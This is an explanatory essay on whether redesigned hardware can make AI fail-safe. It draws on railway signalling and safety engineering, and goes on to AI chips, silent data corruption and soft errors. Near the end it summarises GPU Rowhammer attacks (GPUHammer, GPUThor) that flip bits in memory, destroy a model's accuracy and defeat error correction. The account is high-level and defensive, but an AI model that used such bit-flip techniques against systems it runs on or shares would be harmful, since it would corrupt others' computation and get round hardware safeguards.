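# Can redesigned hardware make AI fail-safe, and what can AI learn from safety engineering?

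## What does fail-safe mean, and what are the parts of an AI system?

A fail-safe system moves to a state that does little or no harm when part of it fails. Engineers build lifts, railway signals, nuclear reactors and chemical plants this way. Over a century and a half, they have developed safety engineering, a set of methods for working out what can fail and what should happen when it does. People now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which mistakes can cost money or kill people, such as driving and medical advice. Whether the older methods apply to AI, and whether new computer hardware would help, depends on what "fail-safe" requires of a design and on what an AI system consists of.

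The definition depends on the idea of a safe state, a condition the system can enter and stay in without causing harm. For a train, the safe state is standing still.

### The railway track circuit

Railway signals were not always fail-safe. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) describes an automatic signal that the American inventor William Robinson installed at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. When a train entered a stretch of line, its wheels pressed a lever that closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. Another lever at the far end set it back to "all clear". The railway company was satisfied, but Robinson reviewed his design and found several ways for the signal to show "all clear" when the track was occupied. If a train broke in two, the front part could clear the signal while the rear part was still on the line. A train could also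 enter from a siding without touching the first lever. If a wire broke or the battery died, the signal would show "all clear" whether or not there was a train on the track.

His solution, which he patented in 1872, reversed the role of the current. Insulated joints divide the rails into sections about a mile long. A battery at one end of a section sends a weak current through the rails to the coil of a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet, at the other end. While the current flows, the magnet holds the relay closed, which keeps the signal at clear. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current bypasses the coil. The relay opens, and a counterweight pulls the signal to danger.

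A broken rail or a cut wire interrupts the same current, and a dead battery supplies none. In each case the relay loses power, as it would if a train had arrived, and the signal turns to stop. No part of the circuit has to detect or diagnose the fault.

The relay needs the same care, since one that stuck closed would undo all this. *Automatic Train Control Technology*, an appendix that the US Office of Technology Assessment edited from material by Battelle Columbus Laboratories, describes how signal engineers guard against this. Gravity, rather than a spring, returns the relay to its open position. At least one contact in each pair is made of carbon, or carbon with silver, which cannot weld shut. Engineers treat the remaining chance of a relay staying closed without power as zero for practical purposes. Drivers must also treat a dark signal as a stop signal, so even a burnt-out green lamp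 halts the train.

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* of signal systems now require nearly all control circuits that affect train safety to follow the closed circuit principle. The drawback is that faults can delay trains when nothing dangerous has happened. According to *Track circuits explained* (2019), from Britain's Network Rail, a failed track circuit will normally "act as if a train is present", so a blown fuse or a stolen cable can hold up a line.

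The design does not cover every failure. Sand, rust or leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels, so that a train fails to short the circuit. A more serious failure occurred in June 2009, when a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped one near Fort Totten station and nine people died. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the collision to electronic modules in the track circuit, which had begun to oscillate in a way that mimicked the signal of an empty track. The control system no longer detected the stopped train and sent the one behind it a command for 55 miles an hour. Traffic would have stopped if the modules had gone dead, but the fail-safe design had no defence against a false signal that looked valid.

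A system is fail-safe only relative to a list of failures. The track circuit is fail-safe because it has a safe state and because nearly every failure of its rails, wires or batteries cuts the power, which puts it in that state.

### Inherently safe and fail-operational systems

A fail-safe railway still has the hazard of two heavy trains on one line, whereas an inherently safe design removes the hazard. The idea took shape in the chemical industry, where Trevor Kletz of the British company ICI gave a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" (CEP, 2012). A valve that springs shut in a power cut makes a tank of poison fail-safe, but switching to a process that needs no poison removes the need for the valve. Similarly, a branch line with a single train is inherently safe against collisions between trains, though its service would be too infrequent for most passengers.

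Some systems have no safe state within reach. An airliner a few seconds from the runway cannot stop, and switching off its controls in response to a fault would be dangerous. Designers of such systems aim for fail-operational behaviour, which means the system keeps working after a failure. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* gives the usual test for automatic landing: if something fails below the "alert height", a set height above the runway, the aircraft can still complete the approach, flare and landing automatically. In work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mulcare, Downing and Smith developed a digital flight control system for critical functions in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. The system is "double fail-operational", meaning it keeps working after two failures.

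A fail-operational system needs more than a counterweight: it needs spare channels or a backup controller, a way to tell which channel is wrong, and some assurance that the spare will not fail for the same reason as the original. Whether designers can get that assurance depends on the kind of failure they are guarding against.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety standards divide failures by cause. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the definitions in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation will remove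 it.

Manufacturers can measure the rate of random hardware failures. The chip industry uses a unit called FIT, or failures in time, which is the number of failures expected in a billion device-hours. A chip rated at 100 FIT would run on average for ten million hours, more than a thousand years, before failing. Ten thousand such chips in one building would produce a failure about every thousand hours, or six weeks, which an operator can plan for with spares and checks.

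A systematic failure has no such rate. Suppose a programmer has forgotten leap years. The program works for four years, then fails on 29 February on every machine that runs it, including any spare, at the same moment. The mistake causes a failure only under a triggering condition, but does so whenever that condition returns. Testing can miss the mistake until someone tests under that condition. Lundteigen and Rausand note that if the trigger occurs at random, the failures will look random too. Replacing the hardware will not fix them.

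Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, explains that rates of random hardware failure must meet numerical targets, while manufacturers manage systematic failures through rigorous development processes and leave them out of those rates. A chip can therefore have an excellent FIT rate even if the program it runs is full of mistakes.

Systematic failures also make up a substantial share. *Out of control* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analyses incidents in which industrial control systems failed. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade-press summary, gives the breakdown for 34 incidents. The primary cause in 44% was an inadequate specification, meaning a poor statement of what the system must and must not do, so the fault existed before the system was switched on. Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%,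 operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%. These incidents are only a sample, and the analysis dates back to the first edition in 1995.

### The layers of an AI system

An AI assistant that a company uses to pay its invoices has chips and memory at its lowest level. The chips are often graphics processors, originally developed for drawing images. They multiply and add numbers very quickly, and the memory stores the numbers. The chips run numerical code, which is ordinary software in the sense that someone wrote its instructions. This code splits a huge calculation into pieces, spreads them over many chips and collects the results.

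The next layer is the weights, the numbers that the calculation uses. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, typically has billions of them. The software turns the text of the invoice into numbers and combines these with the weights in a long, fixed sequence of simple operations. The result is a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Nothing in the numerical code concerns invoices, so if the assistant can tell a total from a tax number, that ability comes from the weights. A program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data is called a learned model.

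Another piece of ordinary software surrounds the model. It assembles the text the model receives and connects the model's output to tools such as a search engine, a database or, in this example, the company's bank account. When the model's output has the format of a payment order, this program sends the money. The outermost layer consists of the people and machines the system acts on: the clerk who approves the payment, with or without checking it, the bank, and the supplier. Kletz's principle applies unchanged at this boundary, since an assistant with no access to the account cannot pay the wrong supplier.

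Suppose the assistant pays £12,000 on a bill for £1,200. The cause could be a flipped bit in memory, a bug in the numerical code, or weights that lead the model to misread a smudged decimal point. The surrounding program may lack a limit on payments, or the clerk may have stopped checking months ago. The bank statement looks the same in every case, but the remedy differs, and a better chip is the obvious remedy only for the flipped bit.

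*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey for people who build AI systems, sorts weaknesses in robustness into three levels: data, algorithms and systems. The data level includes a driving system that was trained on sunny scenes and then meets rain at night. The algorithm level includes deliberate attacks, such as patterned glasses that defeat a face-recognition system, and the system level includes an image so large that it makes the software hang. None of these problems starts in a processor or its memory, which shows how much can go wrong while the hardware works perfectly. The survey is only weak evidence about how often chips cause failures, because it doesn't count incidents or claim to be exhaustive.

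### What training does

Training is the process that sets the weights. They start out as more or less random numbers. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next examples. For a weight *w*, an error *E* and a small step size *η*, the rule is:

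*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (slope of *E* with respect to *w*)

For example, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, which it multiplies by its input, and the only training example has input 3 and correct output 9. If *w* starts at 2, the output is 6 and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising *w* will lower the error. With a step size of 0.01, *w* moves to 2.18, the output to 6.54 and the squared error to about 6.05. After enough rounds, *w* settles very near 3.

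Nobody told the computer to multiply by three, though in this toy case anyone can read that rule off the weight afterwards. In a language model, training adjusts billions of weights together to improve the model's predictions of the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Later stages adjust them again, using people's ratings or automatic scores of the model's answers. The developers choose the data, the measure of error and the layout of the calculation, but nobody writes the resulting rule. Researchers can recover parts of it afterwards by studying the weights.

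A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, against which someone can check it. Track circuits have one. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the relay to drop when a connection of 0.06 ohm is placed across dry rails, and an inspector with a resistor can check a circuit in a minute. Calling an AI system learned rather than specified means that it has no comparable statement for "reads invoices correctly", let alone for "gives no help to people who mean harm". Developers write long documents about how their models should behave, but these are aims for the training, and the model does not execute them line by line as a computer executes a program.

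An error that training leaves in the weights is a systematic failure. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so every copy is prone to misread the same smudged invoice, whether it runs on old chips or new ones. A chatbot can still answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, because its software usually picks each fragment of text partly by chance. But the weights determine the probabilities, and a new chip doesn't change them. A wrong answer also has the same form as a right one. Unlike a broken rail, it doesn't cut off the current to a relay, so the model's failure is closer to that of the modules at Fort Totten.

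### The claim about hardware

The claim is that AI fails dangerously partly because it runs on hardware designed for ordinary computing. Purpose-built hardware could remove those failures, much as Robinson's closed circuit removed the false "all clear".

Which failures occur in which layer, and which of the older safety engineering methods need a specification or a safe state that a learned system may lack? Stopping is usually safe for a chatbot, even in mid-sentence, but not for a car in fast traffic or an assistant that has moved half of a company's records from one database to another.

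## Does AI run on hardware designed for other work?

In 2012, AI ran on hardware designed for other work. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won that year's leading image-recognition contest with a neural network, a learned model built from layers of weighted sums. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Since then, chip companies have redesigned graphics processors around neural networks, and Google, Amazon and OpenAI have designed chips almost solely for neural networks.

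### From graphics to neural networks

A graphics processor (GPU) calculates the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Each pixel needs much the same arithmetic, so designers filled the chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out one instruction on many numbers at once. A central processor (CPU), which runs software such as an operating system or a spreadsheet, has far fewer of these units. Much of its area is used for memory and circuits that predict what the program will do next.

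Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic as graphics. Each output *y* of a layer is a sum of the inputs *x*, multiplied by weights *w*:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A neural network layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes nearly 17 million multiplications, and all the outputs can be computed at the same time. In 2007, Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, released tools that let programmers use its chips for calculations other than graphics, and researchers found that the chips were well suited to neural networks.

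GPU stands for "graphics processing unit", but Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are no longer designed mainly for graphics. In 2017 Nvidia began adding units to them that only multiply and add blocks of numbers, which is most of what a neural network requires. The H100, its main AI chip of 2022, has no port for a monitor.

### Chips designed for AI

Google began designing its own chip in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Its engineers aimed for ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money, and had the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) running in data centres 15 months after they started. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes this first TPU, which handled only inference, the running of a finished model. Google went on buying GPUs for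 training.

The chip has a grid of 256 by 256 cells at its centre. It first loads one weight into each cell. Inputs then enter from the left and move across the grid, one cell per clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum down, so finished sums come out at the bottom. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times. That saves energy, because reading from a large memory uses much more energy than the arithmetic. The clock ticks 700 million times a second, and each of the 65,536 cells does two operations per tick, which gives about 92 trillion operations a second.

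The TPU ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times faster on average than the CPU and GPU of its day, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. It has about a dozen instructions, its control circuits take up 2% of the chip, and it is poorly suited to ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

Later TPUs could also train models, and Amazon followed with its own training chip, Trainium. Other companies concentrated on inference, where the main bottleneck is moving weights between the memory and the arithmetic units. Cerebras makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, the dinner-plate-sized disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Groq's software schedules each operation to an exact clock tick in advance, so the chip doesn't have to. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that both companies put large amounts of fast memory on the chip itself, so that less data has to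 travel.

OpenAI joined them in June 2026 with Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom in nine months. OpenAI (2026) describes it as "not a general-purpose accelerator adapted from earlier AI workloads", wording close to that of the redesign claim.

### What frontier AI runs on in 2026

Chip companies rarely publish sales by model, so the best figures are estimates. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second by the H100's figure. This measure ignores memory and software, so it is a rough guide to how useful a chip is in practice.

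Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. Google owned about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and nearly 4 million of those were TPUs. Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia supplied most of what the other large American cloud companies owned. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives figures for individual developers, but these are more tentative.

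| Developer | Computing power at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Nvidia GPUs |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Google DeepMind | somewhat under 2 million | TPUs |
| Meta's AI lab | well under 2.3 million | Nvidia GPUs |

Trainium2 chips at one Amazon site in Indiana made up about 500,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents. The company's October 2026 share prospectus describes software that spreads its work over Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to the summary in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

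OpenAI is moving the same way, but more slowly. It expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, and the chip isn't designed for training. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) therefore concluded that the company was still highly dependent on Nvidia. In October, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported the planned purchase, citing one person familiar with it. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI had advertised for an engineer to adapt its leading models to Google's TPUs, for training as well as inference.

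Models also fail dangerously on TPUs, the chips Google designed for neural networks, which suggests that general-purpose chips don't cause these failures. Google has used TPUs since 2015, yet in May 2024 its AI search summaries told people to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. This is only one anecdote, and Google's models differ from OpenAI's in data and training as well as chips. Anthropic provides a better comparison because it runs the same Claude weights, with the same flaws, on several makes of chip, with only small differences in rounding.

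The premise is therefore only partly true. CPUs still run the software around the model, including the part that sends a payment order to the bank, and that software has all the weaknesses of ordinary computing. The model itself runs on chips designed for AI, and a better criticism of those chips than "general-purpose" would be that engineers paid little attention to safety when designing them.

### What the designers wanted

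The first TPU's designers wanted speed, low energy use and low cost, and they were willing to give up precision. Training normally uses numbers with a fractional part and a wide range, which need large circuits. For inference, Google rounded each weight to one of 256 levels, which fit in 8 bits. If a model's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the levels are evenly spaced, the largest rounding error with *b* bits is:

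largest error = 1 / (2ᵇ − 1)

With 8 bits that is about 0.004, which is usually small enough to leave the answers nearly unchanged. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth as much energy and chip area as multiplying 16-bit numbers with fractions. The saving is so large that 8-bit arithmetic is now common in training too.

The TPU has none of the CPU's guesswork, so a calculation takes a predictable time. Google wanted this because people using search or translation dislike waiting, and the engineers had promised that 99% of requests would meet a time limit. Predictable timing would also help a railway or aircraft engineer prove that a command will arrive in time, although it has no bearing on whether the command is right.

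The other feature is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the chip can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. Google insisted on it for any chip in its data centres and ruled out one generation of Nvidia GPUs that lacked it. Reliability was therefore a requirement, at least for stored numbers. On the Nvidia chip that Google used for comparison, error correction and a lower clock speed together cut the memory's data rate by a third.

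Jalapeño's stated aims are much the same a decade later. In its announcement, OpenAI promises better performance per watt, less movement of data and the flexibility to run every large language model. It also promises "more reliable" AI, but its example is dependable access when demand is high. Safety isn't among the aims, and a chip that can run every language model will run dangerous ones just as efficiently.

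Chips for cars, aircraft and spacecraft are the main exception. Car makers buy processors that run the same instructions twice and compare the results, and NASA's Perseverance rover carries a processor built to withstand radiation on Mars. A wrong result can destroy the vehicle, and cars and aircraft must also meet safety standards. A data centre can usually restart a failed job, so its owner has less reason to pay for such features.

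### A model fixed in silicon

The Canadian company Taalas has built a chip that is about as specialized as a chip can be. The HC1, its first chip, contains one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The weights are part of the chip's physical structure. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip cannot run any other model.

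Taalas built the weights into its chip for speed. Ordinary AI chips fetch weights from separate memory, which is slow and takes power. Taalas's chip holds them beside the arithmetic circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them. Taalas's co-founder Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces 17,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, at a tenth of the power. The company needs two months to turn a new model into a chip. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. In an announcement that is also about performance and efficiency, AMD (2026) says it plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs.

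Building the weights into the chip's wiring has a safety benefit that Taalas does not advertise. On a GPU, a stray particle can flip a bit in a stored weight, a faulty update can overwrite a block of weights, and an intruder can replace the whole file with another model. None of this can happen to weights in the wiring. An inspector who has tested one HC1 also knows which weights every other HC1 contains, whereas nobody can be sure which weights a rented server is running. But the user's text and the intermediate results are still stored in ordinary memory, where a fault can corrupt them.

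Errors in the weights are harder to fix on an HC1 than on a GPU. Suppose Llama misreads smudged invoices. On a GPU, the developer retrains the model and copies a new file to every machine, perhaps within hours. An HC1 has the weights wired into the chip, so the developer has to wait two months for a new chip and then replace every old one by hand.

Taalas leaves one way round this. The HC1 supports low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without changing the original ones. If *W* is the fixed table of weights in a layer and *x* the input, an adapter adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*:

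*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *W* holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. That may be enough to teach the model a new invoice format. But to be useful for corrections, the adapter has to sit in rewritable memory, where faults and intruders can alter it too, so the operator regains some ability to fix the model but loses some of the protection.

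Taalas also changed the model for its first chip by reducing the weights to 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic concedes that the answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU. By the formula above, evenly spaced 3-bit levels would allow errors of up to 0.14, more than thirty times the 8-bit figure. Safety tests of Llama on a GPU therefore don't fully carry over to the HC1. The second generation uses a standard 4-bit format, which should bring its answers closer to a GPU's.

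### Three versions of the claim

"Redesign the hardware" can mean at least three different things, and people who agree with the slogan may want quite different chips.

One proposal is to make chips that calculate more reliably. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google argued for this in *Cores that don't count* (2021), which reported that a few processor cores in the company's data centres occasionally gave wrong results without any error signal. Better testing and built-in checks would catch more of these faults. This would help the chip carry out the model's calculation correctly, whatever that calculation is.

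Another is for chips that isolate and protect software. The best-developed example is CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. In an ordinary processor, a program refers to a place in memory by a plain number, and a bug or an attacker can change that number to reach data that belongs to something else. CHERI attaches limits to each reference, and the processor blocks any access outside them. For the invoice assistant, this could stop a malicious file from taking over the program that holds the bank password, but it would not stop the assistant from using its legitimate access to pay the wrong amount.

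The most ambitious proposal is for chips that run only approved software. Games consoles already do this in a simple way, by checking for the manufacturer's digital signature before they start a game. A signature shows who approved the software, but not whether they were right to approve it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) goes further and proposes hardware that would run software only if it came with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Such a chip could in principle block a dangerous model even if the model calculates perfectly and stays within its own memory, provided that someone can define "dangerous" precisely.

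## Which AI failures start in the hardware?

Some AI failures start in the chips. A defective processor can give wrong results during training, a stray particle can flip a bit while a model is answering, and an attacker can flip bits on purpose. Software is the main reason a chatbot answers the same question differently each time, although people also blame the hardware for this.

### Silent data corruption in training

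Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. In data centres, the usual cause is a chip defect that factory tests missed or that developed as the chip aged. A defective chip may calculate correctly for weeks and go wrong only at a certain temperature or under heavy load. Training a large model tends to expose these defects because it keeps thousands of chips near full load for weeks or months.

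Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, and attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Both counts appear in work by Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. Meta's figures give a rate per chip:

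6 events / (16,000 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour ≈ 290 FIT

That is one event in about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which is rare for a single chip but means one every nine days across 16,000 chips. The true rate is probably higher, since Meta could only count the corruption it noticed.

To find out what the corruption does to a model, Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 faulty servers that a cloud company had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They paired each with a healthy server and ran the same training on both. Their software fixed the order of every instruction, so any two healthy servers gave identical results down to the last bit. Any difference within a pair therefore had to come from the fault.

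They compared each faulty server with a healthy one at three levels. At the finest, they checked the output of each part of each layer, then overwrote the faulty server's numbers with the healthy server's so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 servers made mistakes in this test, often in bursts separated by long correct stretches. On the worst server, nearly 3% of the numbers from one type of calculation were wrong. On most of the others, fewer than one in 10,000 were wrong, but a wrong number could be off by more than 100 times its correct size.

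The next comparison covered a single training step. Each step needs a gradient, which is the list of error slopes for all the weights. If *g* is the healthy server's gradient and *g′* the faulty server's, the size of the disturbance is:

relative error = ‖*g′* − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares. The highest value at any step on any server was 5.1%, and 12 of the 15 servers never reached 2%. Training usually works despite more noise than this, because each step estimates the slopes from a small sample of the data.

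Finally, the researchers let the errors accumulate. The training loss, a running measure of how far off the model's predictions are, stayed almost identical within each pair, but the weights drifted apart. One server made no errors for 450 steps, but after its first errors, its weights drifted about as fast as those on servers with far more frequent errors. A small error seems to be enough to put training on a different path, which usually leads to a model that is about as good.

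The exception came in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small language model, on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and the answers differed no more than they would have if the training examples had been shuffled. But on one server, the loss jumped shortly before the end of a run, and the resulting model scored zero on a set of reading questions, compared with 91% for the healthy server's model.

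If a random failure on one server slightly damages a model and the model still passes its tests, the failure becomes systematic because every copy of the model has the same damage. This is more dangerous than damage that makes the model get every question wrong, which a developer would easily notice.

### Which faults fade and which persist

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of slight damage on a larger scale. They simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 and recorded the wrong numbers that got past the chip's checks. They then replayed these errors in 7,664 training runs of two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one faulty GPU among 16.

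Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Between 57% and 76% of the training runs, depending mainly on the number format, ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Faults that struck in 1% of training steps or fewer had no clear effect on perplexity. When the fault struck at every step in a 16-bit format, the median perplexity was 28.6, against 28.5 without faults, but in the worst 5% of those runs it was above 192. Faults early in training did more damage than later ones.

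An engineer watching only the loss would have missed some of the damaged runs. In one group, the loss settled slightly too high without jumping. In another, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run, and models from this group later did worse on two tests of language understanding.

The lasting damage from a fault also depends on where it occurs. Language models use attention to weight the contribution of each earlier token to the current one. Attention sets these weights by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then uses them to mix the tokens' "values", which carry their content. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models. Errors in the values made the loss jump, but later training mostly repaired the damage.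 Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss initially, yet they left the largest error at the end of training. An alarm triggered by jumps in the loss would therefore detect errors in the values but miss the more harmful errors in the queries and keys.

The evidence is less consistent on which half of a training step is more sensitive to faults. Each step runs the model forwards, then works backwards through the layers to find the slopes. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that faults raised the final error almost only when they struck the backward half. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward faults did lasting harm, while errors in the slopes of the weights mostly did not. The number of chips may explain part of the difference. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, whereas Tyagi and colleagues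 averaged the slopes over 16, which dilutes an error from any one chip.

All three teams injected faults at far higher rates than Meta or Google reported, and into models with at most 1.3 billion weights. Their results are useful for deciding which calculations to protect, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often faults leave a leading model damaged after training.

### Soft errors while a model is answering

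A soft error leaves the hardware undamaged. A particle or a dip in voltage flips a bit, the chip uses the wrong number, and the same circuit then works correctly. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips.

Computers usually store numbers with fractions in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign *s*, eight for the exponent *e* and 23 for the fraction *f*:

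value = (−1)ˢ × 1.*f* × 2^(*e* − 127)

The number 0.2 equals 1.6 × 2⁻³, so its exponent bits hold 124, or 01111100 in binary. If the first of those eight bits flips, the exponent becomes 252 and the value becomes 1.6 × 2¹²⁵. Flipping the last bit of the number hardly changes its value.

| Bit that flips in 0.2 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.19999999 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.1375 |
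| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit | −0.2 |

If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 to 7, changing bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, which is 2¹²⁸ for the highest bit. Changing a bit from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount, which usually does less harm. But the highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and most numbers in a language model are small, so flipping that bit will usually make the number enormous.

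The jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷ comes from *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which traced the wrong number through a model until it changed the output. The researchers flipped bits in an Nvidia GPU's working storage while it ran six small language models. In 4,000 runs per model, they made one to eight flips at random places. On average, a single flip led to an abnormal result in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%.

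These percentages include crashes, which account for most of the rise. A crash is better than a wrong output without a warning, because the operator knows about it and can rerun the job. Wrong outputs without a warning increased much more slowly, perhaps because many runs crashed before producing one. The researchers counted any change in the text as a wrong output, even a harmless synonym, so the figures overstate the number of bad answers.

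The effect of a flip depended on the bit's position, as the arithmetic predicts. Flips in the low-order bits silently changed the output in fewer than 1% of runs, but flips in the highest exponent bit did so in up to 24%. Altenbernd and colleagues found the same pattern in training, where only flips in exponent bits did measurable harm.

The timing of a fault also matters, because an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token. Huang, Di and Li (*Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026) injected faults into three models on 13 kinds of task and found that the models were most vulnerable while processing the prompt and producing the first token.

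Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits in stored weights and found four kinds of spoiled answer. Some were strings of meaningless tokens, some drifted into another language, some broke off early, and some were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. On mathematics problems, high error rates produced mostly gibberish, while low rates produced mostly faulty reasoning. If that holds in practice, the few flips that occur in a real data centre would mostly produce faulty reasoning, which is the hardest of the four to recognise as a hardware fault.

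The evidence for this is weak at the lowest error rate, one flipped bit in a trillion. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so at that rate it would contain 0.13 flipped bits on average, and about seven trials in eight would have none. Much of the faulty reasoning at this error rate probably came from the models themselves, which also make mistakes on sound hardware.

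One in a trillion is also realistic for data-centre memory with error correction, for which Wen and colleagues give a typical range of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹. They give 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation. At 10⁻⁶, the same model would have about 128,000 flipped bits. Soft errors are a minor problem for a chatbot in a data centre, but they could make an unprotected model on a satellite useless.

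### Deliberate bit flips

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program accesses computer memory in a way that disturbs neighbouring cells and flips bits the program has no permission to change. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computers for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a GPU. It reports eight flipped bits on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. A single flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

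Nvidia confirmed the findings and recommended ECC to its customers, according to SecurityWeek. ECC was enough to stop this attack, though it could slow AI work on the card by up to 10%.

The protection lasted about a year. The Toronto group then published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC switched off, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for the first attack. On a related card, the A5000, it flipped about 378,000.

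With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same small block of data. ECC can repair only a single flip, and it may treat three flips as one and change the wrong bit. With ECC switched on, the A6000 had an error it couldn't repair about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use such errors to gain control of the system. They tested ECC only on the A6000 because the cloud company that rented them the other cards didn't let them switch it on.

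The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU, which is possible when several customers share one. All the cards in the 2026 tests use GDDR6 graphics memory. The H100 and similar data-centre chips use a different type of memory, so the results don't show that the largest models are vulnerable to the same attack.

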